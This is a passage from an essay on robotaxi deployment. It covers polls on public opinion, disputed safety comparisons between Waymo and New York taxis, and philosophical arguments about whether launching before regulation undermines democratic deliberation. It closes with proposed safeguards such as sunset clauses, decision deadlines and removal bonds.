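### Opinion before and after robotaxis arrive

In a Pew Research Center poll from February 2026, 71% of Americans expected to feel some discomfort as passengers in a driverless car, though only about 5% had ridden in one (Rogelberg, 2026, *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*).

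Bad news about self-driving cars changes the minds of people who live nowhere near them. AAA, the American motoring organisation, found in late 2017 that 63% of drivers were afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona the following March, the figure rose to 73%.

San Francisco has the clearest record of opinion over time. GrowSF, a local political group, found that 44% of voters supported robotaxis in September 2023 and 67% in July 2025. The first poll came a month after the dispute over Cruise's and Waymo's expansion, when stalled cars were often in the news. Robotaxis were already on the streets by then, so the poll does not measure opinion before deployment, but most residents could not yet hail one. Waymo opened to everyone in the city in June 2024.

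Some of that rise would have happened anyway. Over roughly the same period, the share of American drivers who told AAA they were afraid of self-driving vehicles fell from 68% to 61%, a much smaller change than San Francisco's, though the two polls asked different questions. Cruise, the source of the worst publicity, had also left the city. Living among working robotaxis probably did make people more favourable, but one city and two polls can't show by how much.

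The market research firm J.D. Power has found much more confidence in the technology among people who have ridden in a robotaxi. That difference alone doesn't show that riding increases confidence, because people who already like the idea are more likely to try it. Suppose 40% of a city is favourable, and 20% of those people take a ride, compared with 3% of the rest. Then about 82% of riders would be favourable even if no ride changed anybody's mind.

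A better test surveys the same people before and after they ride in an automated car. Xu and colleagues did this in a 2018 field experiment with 300 Chinese students, and found that they trusted automated cars more after the ride. But these students had agreed to get in, and older, more nervous people might not. A company or city could settle much of this cheaply by offering free rides to a random half of the people on a list and surveying everyone on it a few months later.

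Seeing self-driving cars on the street can also improve the opinions of people who never ride in them. Researchers who analysed a survey of Pittsburgh pedestrians and cyclists in 2019 found that those who had encountered a self-driving car expected more safety benefits from the technology than those who had not. The cars had trained people at the wheel at that time, so the finding is weak evidence of how people would react to a driverless car that blocks a junction.

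### What reached lawmakers, and where it was useful

Deployment produced most of the facts that legislators now argue about, including crash rates and evidence from the power failure. But the quality of the information lawmakers received depended on who had a reason to supply it. Waymo published its mileage because the results were good. Cruise withheld its most damaging fact from the regulators who could suspend it. Companies that don't publish mileage can still ask a city for permission without showing a crash rate.

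Safety evidence from one city has been used in others, though it is sometimes weak. In July 2026 a report from the campaign group Open Plans and a research programme at Hunter College compared Waymo's national record with that of New York's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts. It found that Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was 1.5 times as high. That rate was based on three Waymo crashes, compared with 16 for the New York vehicles, which had driven about eight times as far.

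The small numbers were one weakness. Miller (2026) pointed out another in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* In one of the three Waymo crashes, in San Francisco in January 2025, the Waymo was empty and stopped at a red light. City Journal found a worse problem in the report's New York figures, which showed about 13 serious crashes for each fatal one among all vehicles, but only about one among taxis, Ubers and Lyfts. Professional drivers do not kill nearly everyone they seriously hurt, so the city must have used a much narrower definition of serious injury for them.

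The researchers retracted the safety comparison, according to an editor's note on Nessen's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (2026). By then the claim had been in the news for days or weeks. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* now calls Waymo's record encouraging but based on too few miles. It still recommends that companies compare themselves with professional drivers before they get a licence, which is reasonable if the city first publishes the data needed to do so.

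Waymo objected to the report partly because it said nobody should extrapolate its safety record from one place to another. That is sound, but it also applies to Waymo's own case for opening in New York, where it told Nessen that its record elsewhere made it "hopeful". By Waymo's own figures, its injury rate ranges from 65% below human drivers' in Los Angeles to 90% below in San Francisco, and none of the five areas it reports on has much snow.

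A fault found in one place is better evidence about other places than an accident rate measured there. All of Waymo's cars run broadly the same software, so a car that passes a school bus in Atlanta is a reason to check the cars in Phoenix, even if the weather differs. After California took Waymo off its freeways in November 2026, the company filed two recalls, one covering closed freeway lanes and the other intersections where a person directs the traffic. One report put the number of vehicles at 3,871, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. That was nearly its whole fleet, across every state where it operated.

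## Does launching first undermine democratic deliberation?

Some of the San Francisco residents who objected to robotaxis complained that nobody had asked them. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) quotes people who called themselves "lab rats" and "guinea pigs", and one who wrote, "We did not consent to this." A good crash record doesn't answer that complaint. It concerns deliberation, which means public reasoning about a decision, by citizens and their representatives, while more than one outcome is still open. Critics of launching first can set out their case in four steps:

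1. People exposed to a risk should have a say before anyone imposes it on them.
2. Launching first takes away some of the options the public could have chosen, or makes them more expensive.
3. Companies do this knowingly and gain from it.
4. So the decision the public makes afterwards is not a fair one.

### Objections to each step

Drivers put pedestrians at some risk without asking them. If each person exposed to a risk had to agree to it, nobody could drive. Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, rejects individual consent partly because it would give each person a veto, however large the benefits to everyone else.

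People can have a say in a risk without being able to veto it. Legislatures set the rules for driving licences, speed limits and insurance, so people have had a say in the risks of ordinary traffic even if their side lost the vote. This was partly true of robotaxis in San Francisco too. In 2012, California's legislature, which the city's residents had helped elect, told the Department of Motor Vehicles to write rules for self-driving cars. But those residents make up only about 2% of the state's population, and few of them probably guessed that a general law would lead to driverless cars outside their homes.

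A launch can also add options. Before Uber opened, few people could have voted for ride-hailing because few had heard of it. Voters and their representatives can also change their minds later, as New York's council did when it capped ride-hailing vehicles in 2018. But a later vote can't restore everything. According to Kang, the price of a New York taxi medallion fell from more than $1 million in 2013 to less than $200,000 by 2016. Somebody who borrowed money to buy a medallion in 2013 had therefore lost most of its value two years before the cap. By then the city could no longer open the taxi market gradually and give owners time to adjust.

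For most launches there is no evidence that the company meant to limit lawmakers' choices. There is no sign, for example, that OpenAI released ChatGPT with regulation in mind. Uber is the main exception. Before it started its own service with unlicensed drivers, it lobbied local governments to prosecute Lyft and Sidecar for running such services, and its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, called every Lyft trip a "criminal misdemeanor". Kalanick later said, "We are running a political campaign and the candidate is Uber." The company also built a system called Grayball, which identified government officials and hid its cars from them in the app.

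The public can lose an option whether or not a company planned it, so an argument about that loss alone doesn't need to show a motive. Motive matters more to the claim that the later decision is unfair. Every council makes decisions in circumstances that other people created. A council voting on a tram line has to work around houses and shops built without trams in mind, and nobody calls the vote unfair for that reason. The vote would look unfair if a developer had hurried to build on the only possible route because a vote was coming. The argument is therefore strong against a company that deliberately gets ahead of a decision that belongs to others, but much weaker against one that launched when its product was ready.

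### Hughes's case against breaking the law

Hughes, a philosopher who writes about business ethics, argues that regulatory entrepreneurship is presumptively wrong in a democracy. He uses the term more narrowly than Barry and Pollman do, applying it only to companies that undermine a rule by openly breaking it. His argument therefore does not cover a company that wants the law changed but obeys it in the meantime.

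Hughes starts from property. Every company relies on the law when it expects other people to leave its money and buildings alone, since shares and bank balances exist only because the law created them. Business regulations belong to the same system, because they settle how each firm may use its property to compete. For example, a bar that sells drinks to teenagers takes trade from bars that check ages. Hughes thinks the owner of such a bar demands respect for his own legal rights while ignoring those of his competitors.

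The owner might answer that he breaks only unjust laws. Hughes accepts this answer for laws that nobody could reasonably defend, such as racial segregation. Taxi rules are different because a well-informed person could believe that they reduce traffic, protect passengers or keep drivers' pay up. Even if that person is mistaken, Hughes thinks companies owe them a chance to make their case.

A company might also say that it breaks the law only to change it. Hughes answers with the example of Jane, who believes that walkers should be free to cross private land, so she starts crossing it and encourages others to join her. Trespass law depends on most people obeying it, because catching every walker would take intolerable surveillance. A small minority can therefore end the law in practice, and landowners who might have won a vote never get one. Similarly, if a tenth of a city's residents ignore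 a ban on short-term rentals, the ban fails even if the other nine-tenths support it.

Hughes concludes that a business must obey a regulation if the business relies on large or complicated property rights, well-informed people reasonably think the regulation just, and all citizens have a real chance to influence the law by argument. He admits that existing democracies do not meet the last condition, because officials listen mostly to donors, business leaders and people with access to the media. Anyone who does have that access must still use it, he argues, and a company that can afford lobbyists plainly has it.

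This leaves several exceptions:

- People whom the political process shuts out may disobey an unjust law in order to undermine it.
- So may a company facing a regulator so corrupt that it writes whatever rules the highest bidder wants.
- A company may break a rule that has no reasonable defence. Hughes's example is a French law of 2014 that made some drivers return to base between bookings, apparently only to protect taxis.
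- The argument does not clearly bind somebody who lets out their own home while travelling, since no plausible reform would take that home away.
- Where the law is unclear, a company is perhaps justified in operating until a court decides.

Philadelphia is Hughes's hardest case. The city votes overwhelmingly for Democrats, but a Republican governor had appointed most of the board of the parking authority, which regulated taxis. Medallion owners seem to have had a strong influence on the authority. In 2014 Uber could honestly claim that the rules did not cover its drivers. A judge ruled in 2015 that they did, but Uber kept operating. Hughes thinks it should have stopped and taken its case to the state legislature, which legalised ride-hailing in 2016. He treats the 2016 law as evidence that legislators would have listened earlier.

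That inference is weak, because by 2016 Uber had been carrying passengers in the city for two years, and the legislators might have ignored a company without any passengers. His better evidence is that by 2014 Uber was already spending heavily on lobbying and had hired David Plouffe, a former senior adviser to President Obama, and so could get a hearing. Waymo's experience in Washington, D.C., shows what can happen when a company asks first. A council committee listened to about ten hours of testimony, which is the serious consideration Hughes wants companies to seek, and then the bill failed.

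### Kang's defence

Kang thinks a company that goes ahead when the law is unclear can give the public a say it would otherwise never have had. American cities began limiting taxis in the 1930s, when there were too many cabs and fares had collapsed. The limits stayed long after the emergency had passed, and few voters knew about them. If Uber had obeyed San Francisco's early order to stop, officials would have decided whether to allow the service before most people had ordered a car with an app.

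In Kang's view, a launch creates a "quasi-referendum", in which people try the service and officials see how they react. The company can lose, as Airbnb's experience shows. It organised hosts into clubs in more than 200 cities to defend its business, but many residents came to blame it for higher rents and noisy visitors, and New York now strictly enforces its limits on short lets. Kang does not claim that the companies were public-spirited, and he points out that they had rich investors and well-connected lobbyists, unlike the squatters and civil rights protesters whose lawbreaking other scholars have defended.

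Hughes and Kang disagree less than their titles suggest, because both make some allowance for a company that acts while the law is unclear. They differ mainly over what happens when officials say no. Kang's referendum works only if the government can stop the service when the public turns against it. Hughes's examples, such as trespass and short lets, are laws the government cannot enforce without the public's cooperation. Robotaxis should suit Kang's argument better than ride-hailing did, because California stopped Uber's 16 self-driving cars within a week. But robotaxi companies seldom have an unclear rule to exploit, since California clearly requires a permit and New York a driver.

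The process is also less democratic than the word "referendum" suggests. A real referendum has a date, a question and one vote for each person, while in a quasi-referendum people who use the service are much more likely to be heard than people who don't. In Austin, ride-hailing companies lost a real vote, but the state legislature overrode the result a year later. In California, the companies won the vote on Proposition 22 after an expensive campaign.

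Kang argues more convincingly that people judge a service better after trying it. Support for robotaxis in San Francisco rose after residents could ride in them. But a rider learns about prices, waiting times and how smoothly the car brakes. Nobody can tell from a hundred safe rides whether the cars kill people more or less often than human drivers, or whether they will eventually draw passengers away from the buses.

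### Users as lobbyists

In *Platform Advocacy and the Threat to Deliberative Democracy* (2018), Stemler, a scholar of business law, examines how internet companies turn their users into a political force. Some companies do this openly, for example by asking people to sign a petition in an app. She is more troubled by companies that exploit users' irrational behaviour. She expects this exploitation to have radical effects on deliberative democracy because it helps companies obtain laws that make them even more dominant.

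Digital companies can easily recruit their customers to lobby for them. In Columbia Business School's *When Customers Become Lobbyists*, the researcher Yue explains that older firms often did not know who their customers were or where they lived. An app company can use a customer's location to find the right legislator and prepare the letter. According to UCLA Newsroom, Uber gave away ice cream as a delivery company in Portland, Oregon, where it could not yet carry passengers, and used the delivery data to recruit people to lobby for it. Barry and Pollman report that in New York it offered free rides to passengers who would attend a protest at City Hall, and a T-shirt and a sandwich to passers-by who joined in.

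The people who wrote to City Hall were real, and many of them probably did want to keep Uber. Tenants' groups and charities also hand out letters for their supporters to sign. But a company owns the channel through which it reaches people, and its opponents can't use it. Officials may then mistake the ease of sending a message for conviction. Suppose 100,000 people in a city want to keep a service, 100,000 want to restrict it, and both groups care equally. The app prompts its supporters, and 20% tap the button. Opponents have to find an address and write the letter themselves, and 1% do so. The council receives 20,000 messages on one side and 1,000 on the other, although the city is evenly divided.

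A campaign is closer to democratic participation when its claims are accurate and users can see what the proposed rule would do. Uber's "de Blasio" button fell short of this because the long wait it showed was only the company's prediction. Officials can protect themselves fairly cheaply by surveying a random sample of residents before they count emails. Banning such campaigns would be a bad remedy because it would also silence users with a genuine grievance.

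### Four situations that people confuse

People often criticise companies for "launching first" without saying whether the launch broke a law. The four steps of the argument apply quite differently to legal and illegal launches.

| Situation | Example | Did people have a say first? | Did it remove options or raise their price? | Did the company do so knowingly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a law | Uber in Philadelphia after the 2015 ruling | Yes, but the company ignored the result | Yes | Yes |
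| Acting where no law exists | ChatGPT in 2022 | No | Partly | No sign of it |
| Acting under a permissive law | Tesla in Austin in 2025 | Yes, through the state | Not yet clearly | Unclear |
| Declining to sell | Siri AI on iPhones in the EU | Yes, when the EU passed its law | No, but it may make the law less popular | Disputed |

The whole argument holds only where a company breaks a law, because in that case lawmakers have already decided and the company stops their decision from having any effect.

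Where no law exists, the company disobeys nobody, so Hughes has no objection to it. But the people exposed to the risk have had no say, so the complaint about consent is stronger than when a permissive law allows the launch. Few launches fall outside all existing law. ChatGPT had no AI law to follow in Europe, but Italy's regulator still found that it broke privacy law. How far such a launch limits later choices depends mainly on whether the company can still withdraw the product.

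Where the law permits a launch, people who dislike the result should mostly complain to their legislators. Texas allowed driverless cars in 2017, so Tesla did not take that decision away from anybody when it launched in Austin in 2025. Austin's residents may resent the state for overruling their council, but Tesla was not responsible for that law. Companies have a weaker defence where no legislature has voted, as in Arizona between the governor's 2018 order and the 2021 statute.

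A company that declines to sell a new product because of a rule exposes nobody to a new risk and leaves lawmakers free to keep or change the rule. Lawmakers need to know when a rule keeps products away, so an honest announcement can help them deliberate, but giving a false reason harms deliberation. Withdrawing a product people already depend on is different, because the company can first build that dependence and then use it against lawmakers.

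### Bystanders and public trials

Unlike passengers, pedestrians can't choose whether to encounter a robotaxi. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) compares this with emergency medical research, in which the patient may be unconscious. US federal rules allow such research but don't assume that everyone has agreed to it. Researchers must consult the community and tell the public about the study before and after it. The paper argues that approval by public authorities serves much of the same purpose for self-driving cars. But a community needs information to give informed consent, so companies should share their data.

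Van de Poel develops a similar idea in more detail. He calls a technology experimental if people have little experience of using it, and regards its introduction as a social experiment whether or not anyone planned it as one. He adapts principles from three codes for research on human subjects, including the Nuremberg Code, into 16 conditions for introducing such technologies. Several aim to limit harm by having companies first learn what they can by other means, monitor the results, increase the scale carefully and be willing to stop. Companies should also avoid lock-in, where a society can no longer easily switch to something else.

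Instead of individual consent, he proposes that the people affected should have information and some influence over the experiment, and that a democratically legitimate body should approve it. Because a majority might still sacrifice a few people for everyone else's benefit, he adds that those affected should be able to withdraw, that vulnerable people need extra protection, and that the organisers should compensate people for irreversible harm.

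Uber's tests in Tempe, where one of its cars killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, fell well short of these conditions. Arizona required no permit, so no public body had approved the tests. Herzberg probably didn't know about them, so she could not have withdrawn. The tests did meet the condition that somebody must be able to stop the experiment, since the governor suspended them eight days after her death.

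The conditions are harder to apply where officials have approved a service. Van de Poel does not say which democratic body should give approval, and this was the main dispute in San Francisco, where the state approved the service and the city objected. He also warns against using the conditions as a checklist, since a strong enough moral reason can override any of them. That is sensible, but it means a company and its critics could both cite his framework to support their positions.

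People who live on a robotaxi route have almost no way to opt out. Buocz (2019) reports that the audience at a Vienna lecture by Jack Stilgoe, who studies the governance of new technology, discussed whether cities should label test zones so that bystanders know the risk. Signs would help visitors choose another street, but would do little for residents beyond telling them whom to call about a stalled car.

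Some philosophers doubt that a launch is an experiment. *Editors' Overview* summarises Kroes's argument that control, which scientists depend on, loses its usual meaning in a system made up of people and machines. A company that launches in ten cities for their warm weather has not designed a trial, and may learn little about cold cities.

In *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars*, Stilgoe objects that companies treat crashes after such a launch as data for improving their own software, and he wants them to share that data because the public bears the risk. In May 2016, Joshua Brown died in Florida when his Tesla, driving on its Autopilot system, hit a lorry it had failed to detect. The public heard about the crash only in late June, when Tesla wrote about it on its blog and described Autopilot as being in a "public beta phase".

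Aviation shows that an industry can learn publicly from its failures. American investigators look for the causes of air accidents and publish their findings, and *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, credits this practice with part of the dramatic improvement in air safety.

Better information would still leave out people who object to the purpose of the technology. *Rejecting acceptance* criticises the common assumption that people who learn more about self-driving vehicles will accept and then use them. That assumption treats people as future customers instead of citizens. A resident may agree that Waymo's cars are safe but still want the street space for buses, and a survey of passengers would not record her opinion.

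### When lawmakers never decide

Delay can also deny people a say in the rules. Washington's transport department published its report on self-driving cars three and a half years late, and the council would not advance a bill without it. New York's governor withdrew her plan before legislators voted on it. Old rules stay in force during such delays, whether or not a majority still wants them.

Delaying a launch can also lead to injuries. Suppose 200 robotaxis would drive 11 million miles a year in a city where human drivers have one injury crash every million miles. If the robotaxis had 80% fewer per mile, each year of delay would mean about nine more injury crashes. The true number would be lower, because robotaxis drive some miles without passengers, and those miles don't replace human driving. The people who would be hurt can't know that in advance, so they won't testify at a hearing.

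The tied vote in Washington's committee in November 2026 was a refusal rather than a failure to decide, since members had heard the evidence and voted, and the bill's supporters had lost. The transport department's silence is much harder to defend, because the council had ordered it to report.

Even so, a long delay by lawmakers seems a poor justification for breaking the law, and getting them to vote is a better remedy. The company would have to judge for itself when they had taken too long, and it would benefit from concluding that they had. It can also help cause the delay by lobbying against every bill that contains limits it dislikes.

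### Possible safeguards

Lawmakers could allow early launches while keeping more of their freedom to decide later. Van de Poel's conditions about lock-in and compensation suggest this approach but don't specify what a law should contain.

A legislature could put an end date in the law that permits a service, so that supporters would have to win a second vote to keep it. But renewal easily becomes a formality. Congress often renews expiring programmes together in one large bill, with little debate about each. Legislators would also find it very hard to let a service with 80,000 riders lapse. They would have more freedom if they voted after two years instead of six, but they would then know less about rare accidents. They could partly solve this by holding an early vote on whether the service may grow and a later one on whether it may stay.

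A law can set a deadline for officials to decide and specify what happens if they miss it. Congress did this for military base closures in the 1990s, when an independent commission's list took effect unless Congress rejected it within 45 days. The objection is that the default then matters more than the deadline, since a confused or overworked agency helps the company if the default is approval and its opponents if the default is refusal. A fair compromise would start the countdown only when the company had supplied all the required evidence, and allow no more than a small trial if officials missed the deadline.

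Regulators could require every robotaxi company to publish its mileage, crashes and blocked streets as a condition of operating. Companies can reasonably object that some data would reveal trade secrets, and residents may not want camera footage of their street released. Published figures also lead to bad comparisons, like the one between Waymo and New York's taxis that researchers had to retract. An independent agency could hold the sensitive data and publish totals. But data can't settle every dispute. A council member who opposes robotaxis because they will replace drivers has no reason to change her mind when the crash rate falls.

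Residents could vote on a service before it expands, and the state could promise not to override the result for a few years. Without that promise, the result might be overridden, as Austin's 2016 vote was. A local vote also may not represent the city very well. Turnout in Austin was about 17%, so the 56% who won were fewer than one in ten registered voters. A majority of car owners could vote against a service that matters a great deal to blind residents, and separate votes in every suburb could leave a taxi unable to cross from one to another. A regional vote on the same day as a general election would reduce most of these problems, but it could mean waiting up to two years.

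Before launching, a company could post a removal bond to pay for undoing the launch if lawmakers later decided against it. American coal companies already have to post bonds for restoring the land they mine. For a robotaxi service, the bond could cover refunds, towing and help for people who had come to rely on it. Because the bond would lower the cost of reversal, lawmakers could more easily reject a service that had already launched.

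The main objection to a bond is its price. If a 200-car service had 14,000 regular riders and the city wanted $500 to help each of them switch, the bond would be $7 million, more than the $6 million in permit fees that Washington's bill proposed. A small company that couldn't find that much cash could pay an insurer to guarantee the sum, perhaps for 2% a year, or $140,000. Officials also tend to set bonds too low and then leave them unchanged. The federal minimum for an oil or gas lease stayed at $10,000 from 1960 until 2024. And a bond only helps if somebody can undo the launch, so it would be useless for an AI model whose weights are already on thousands of computers.
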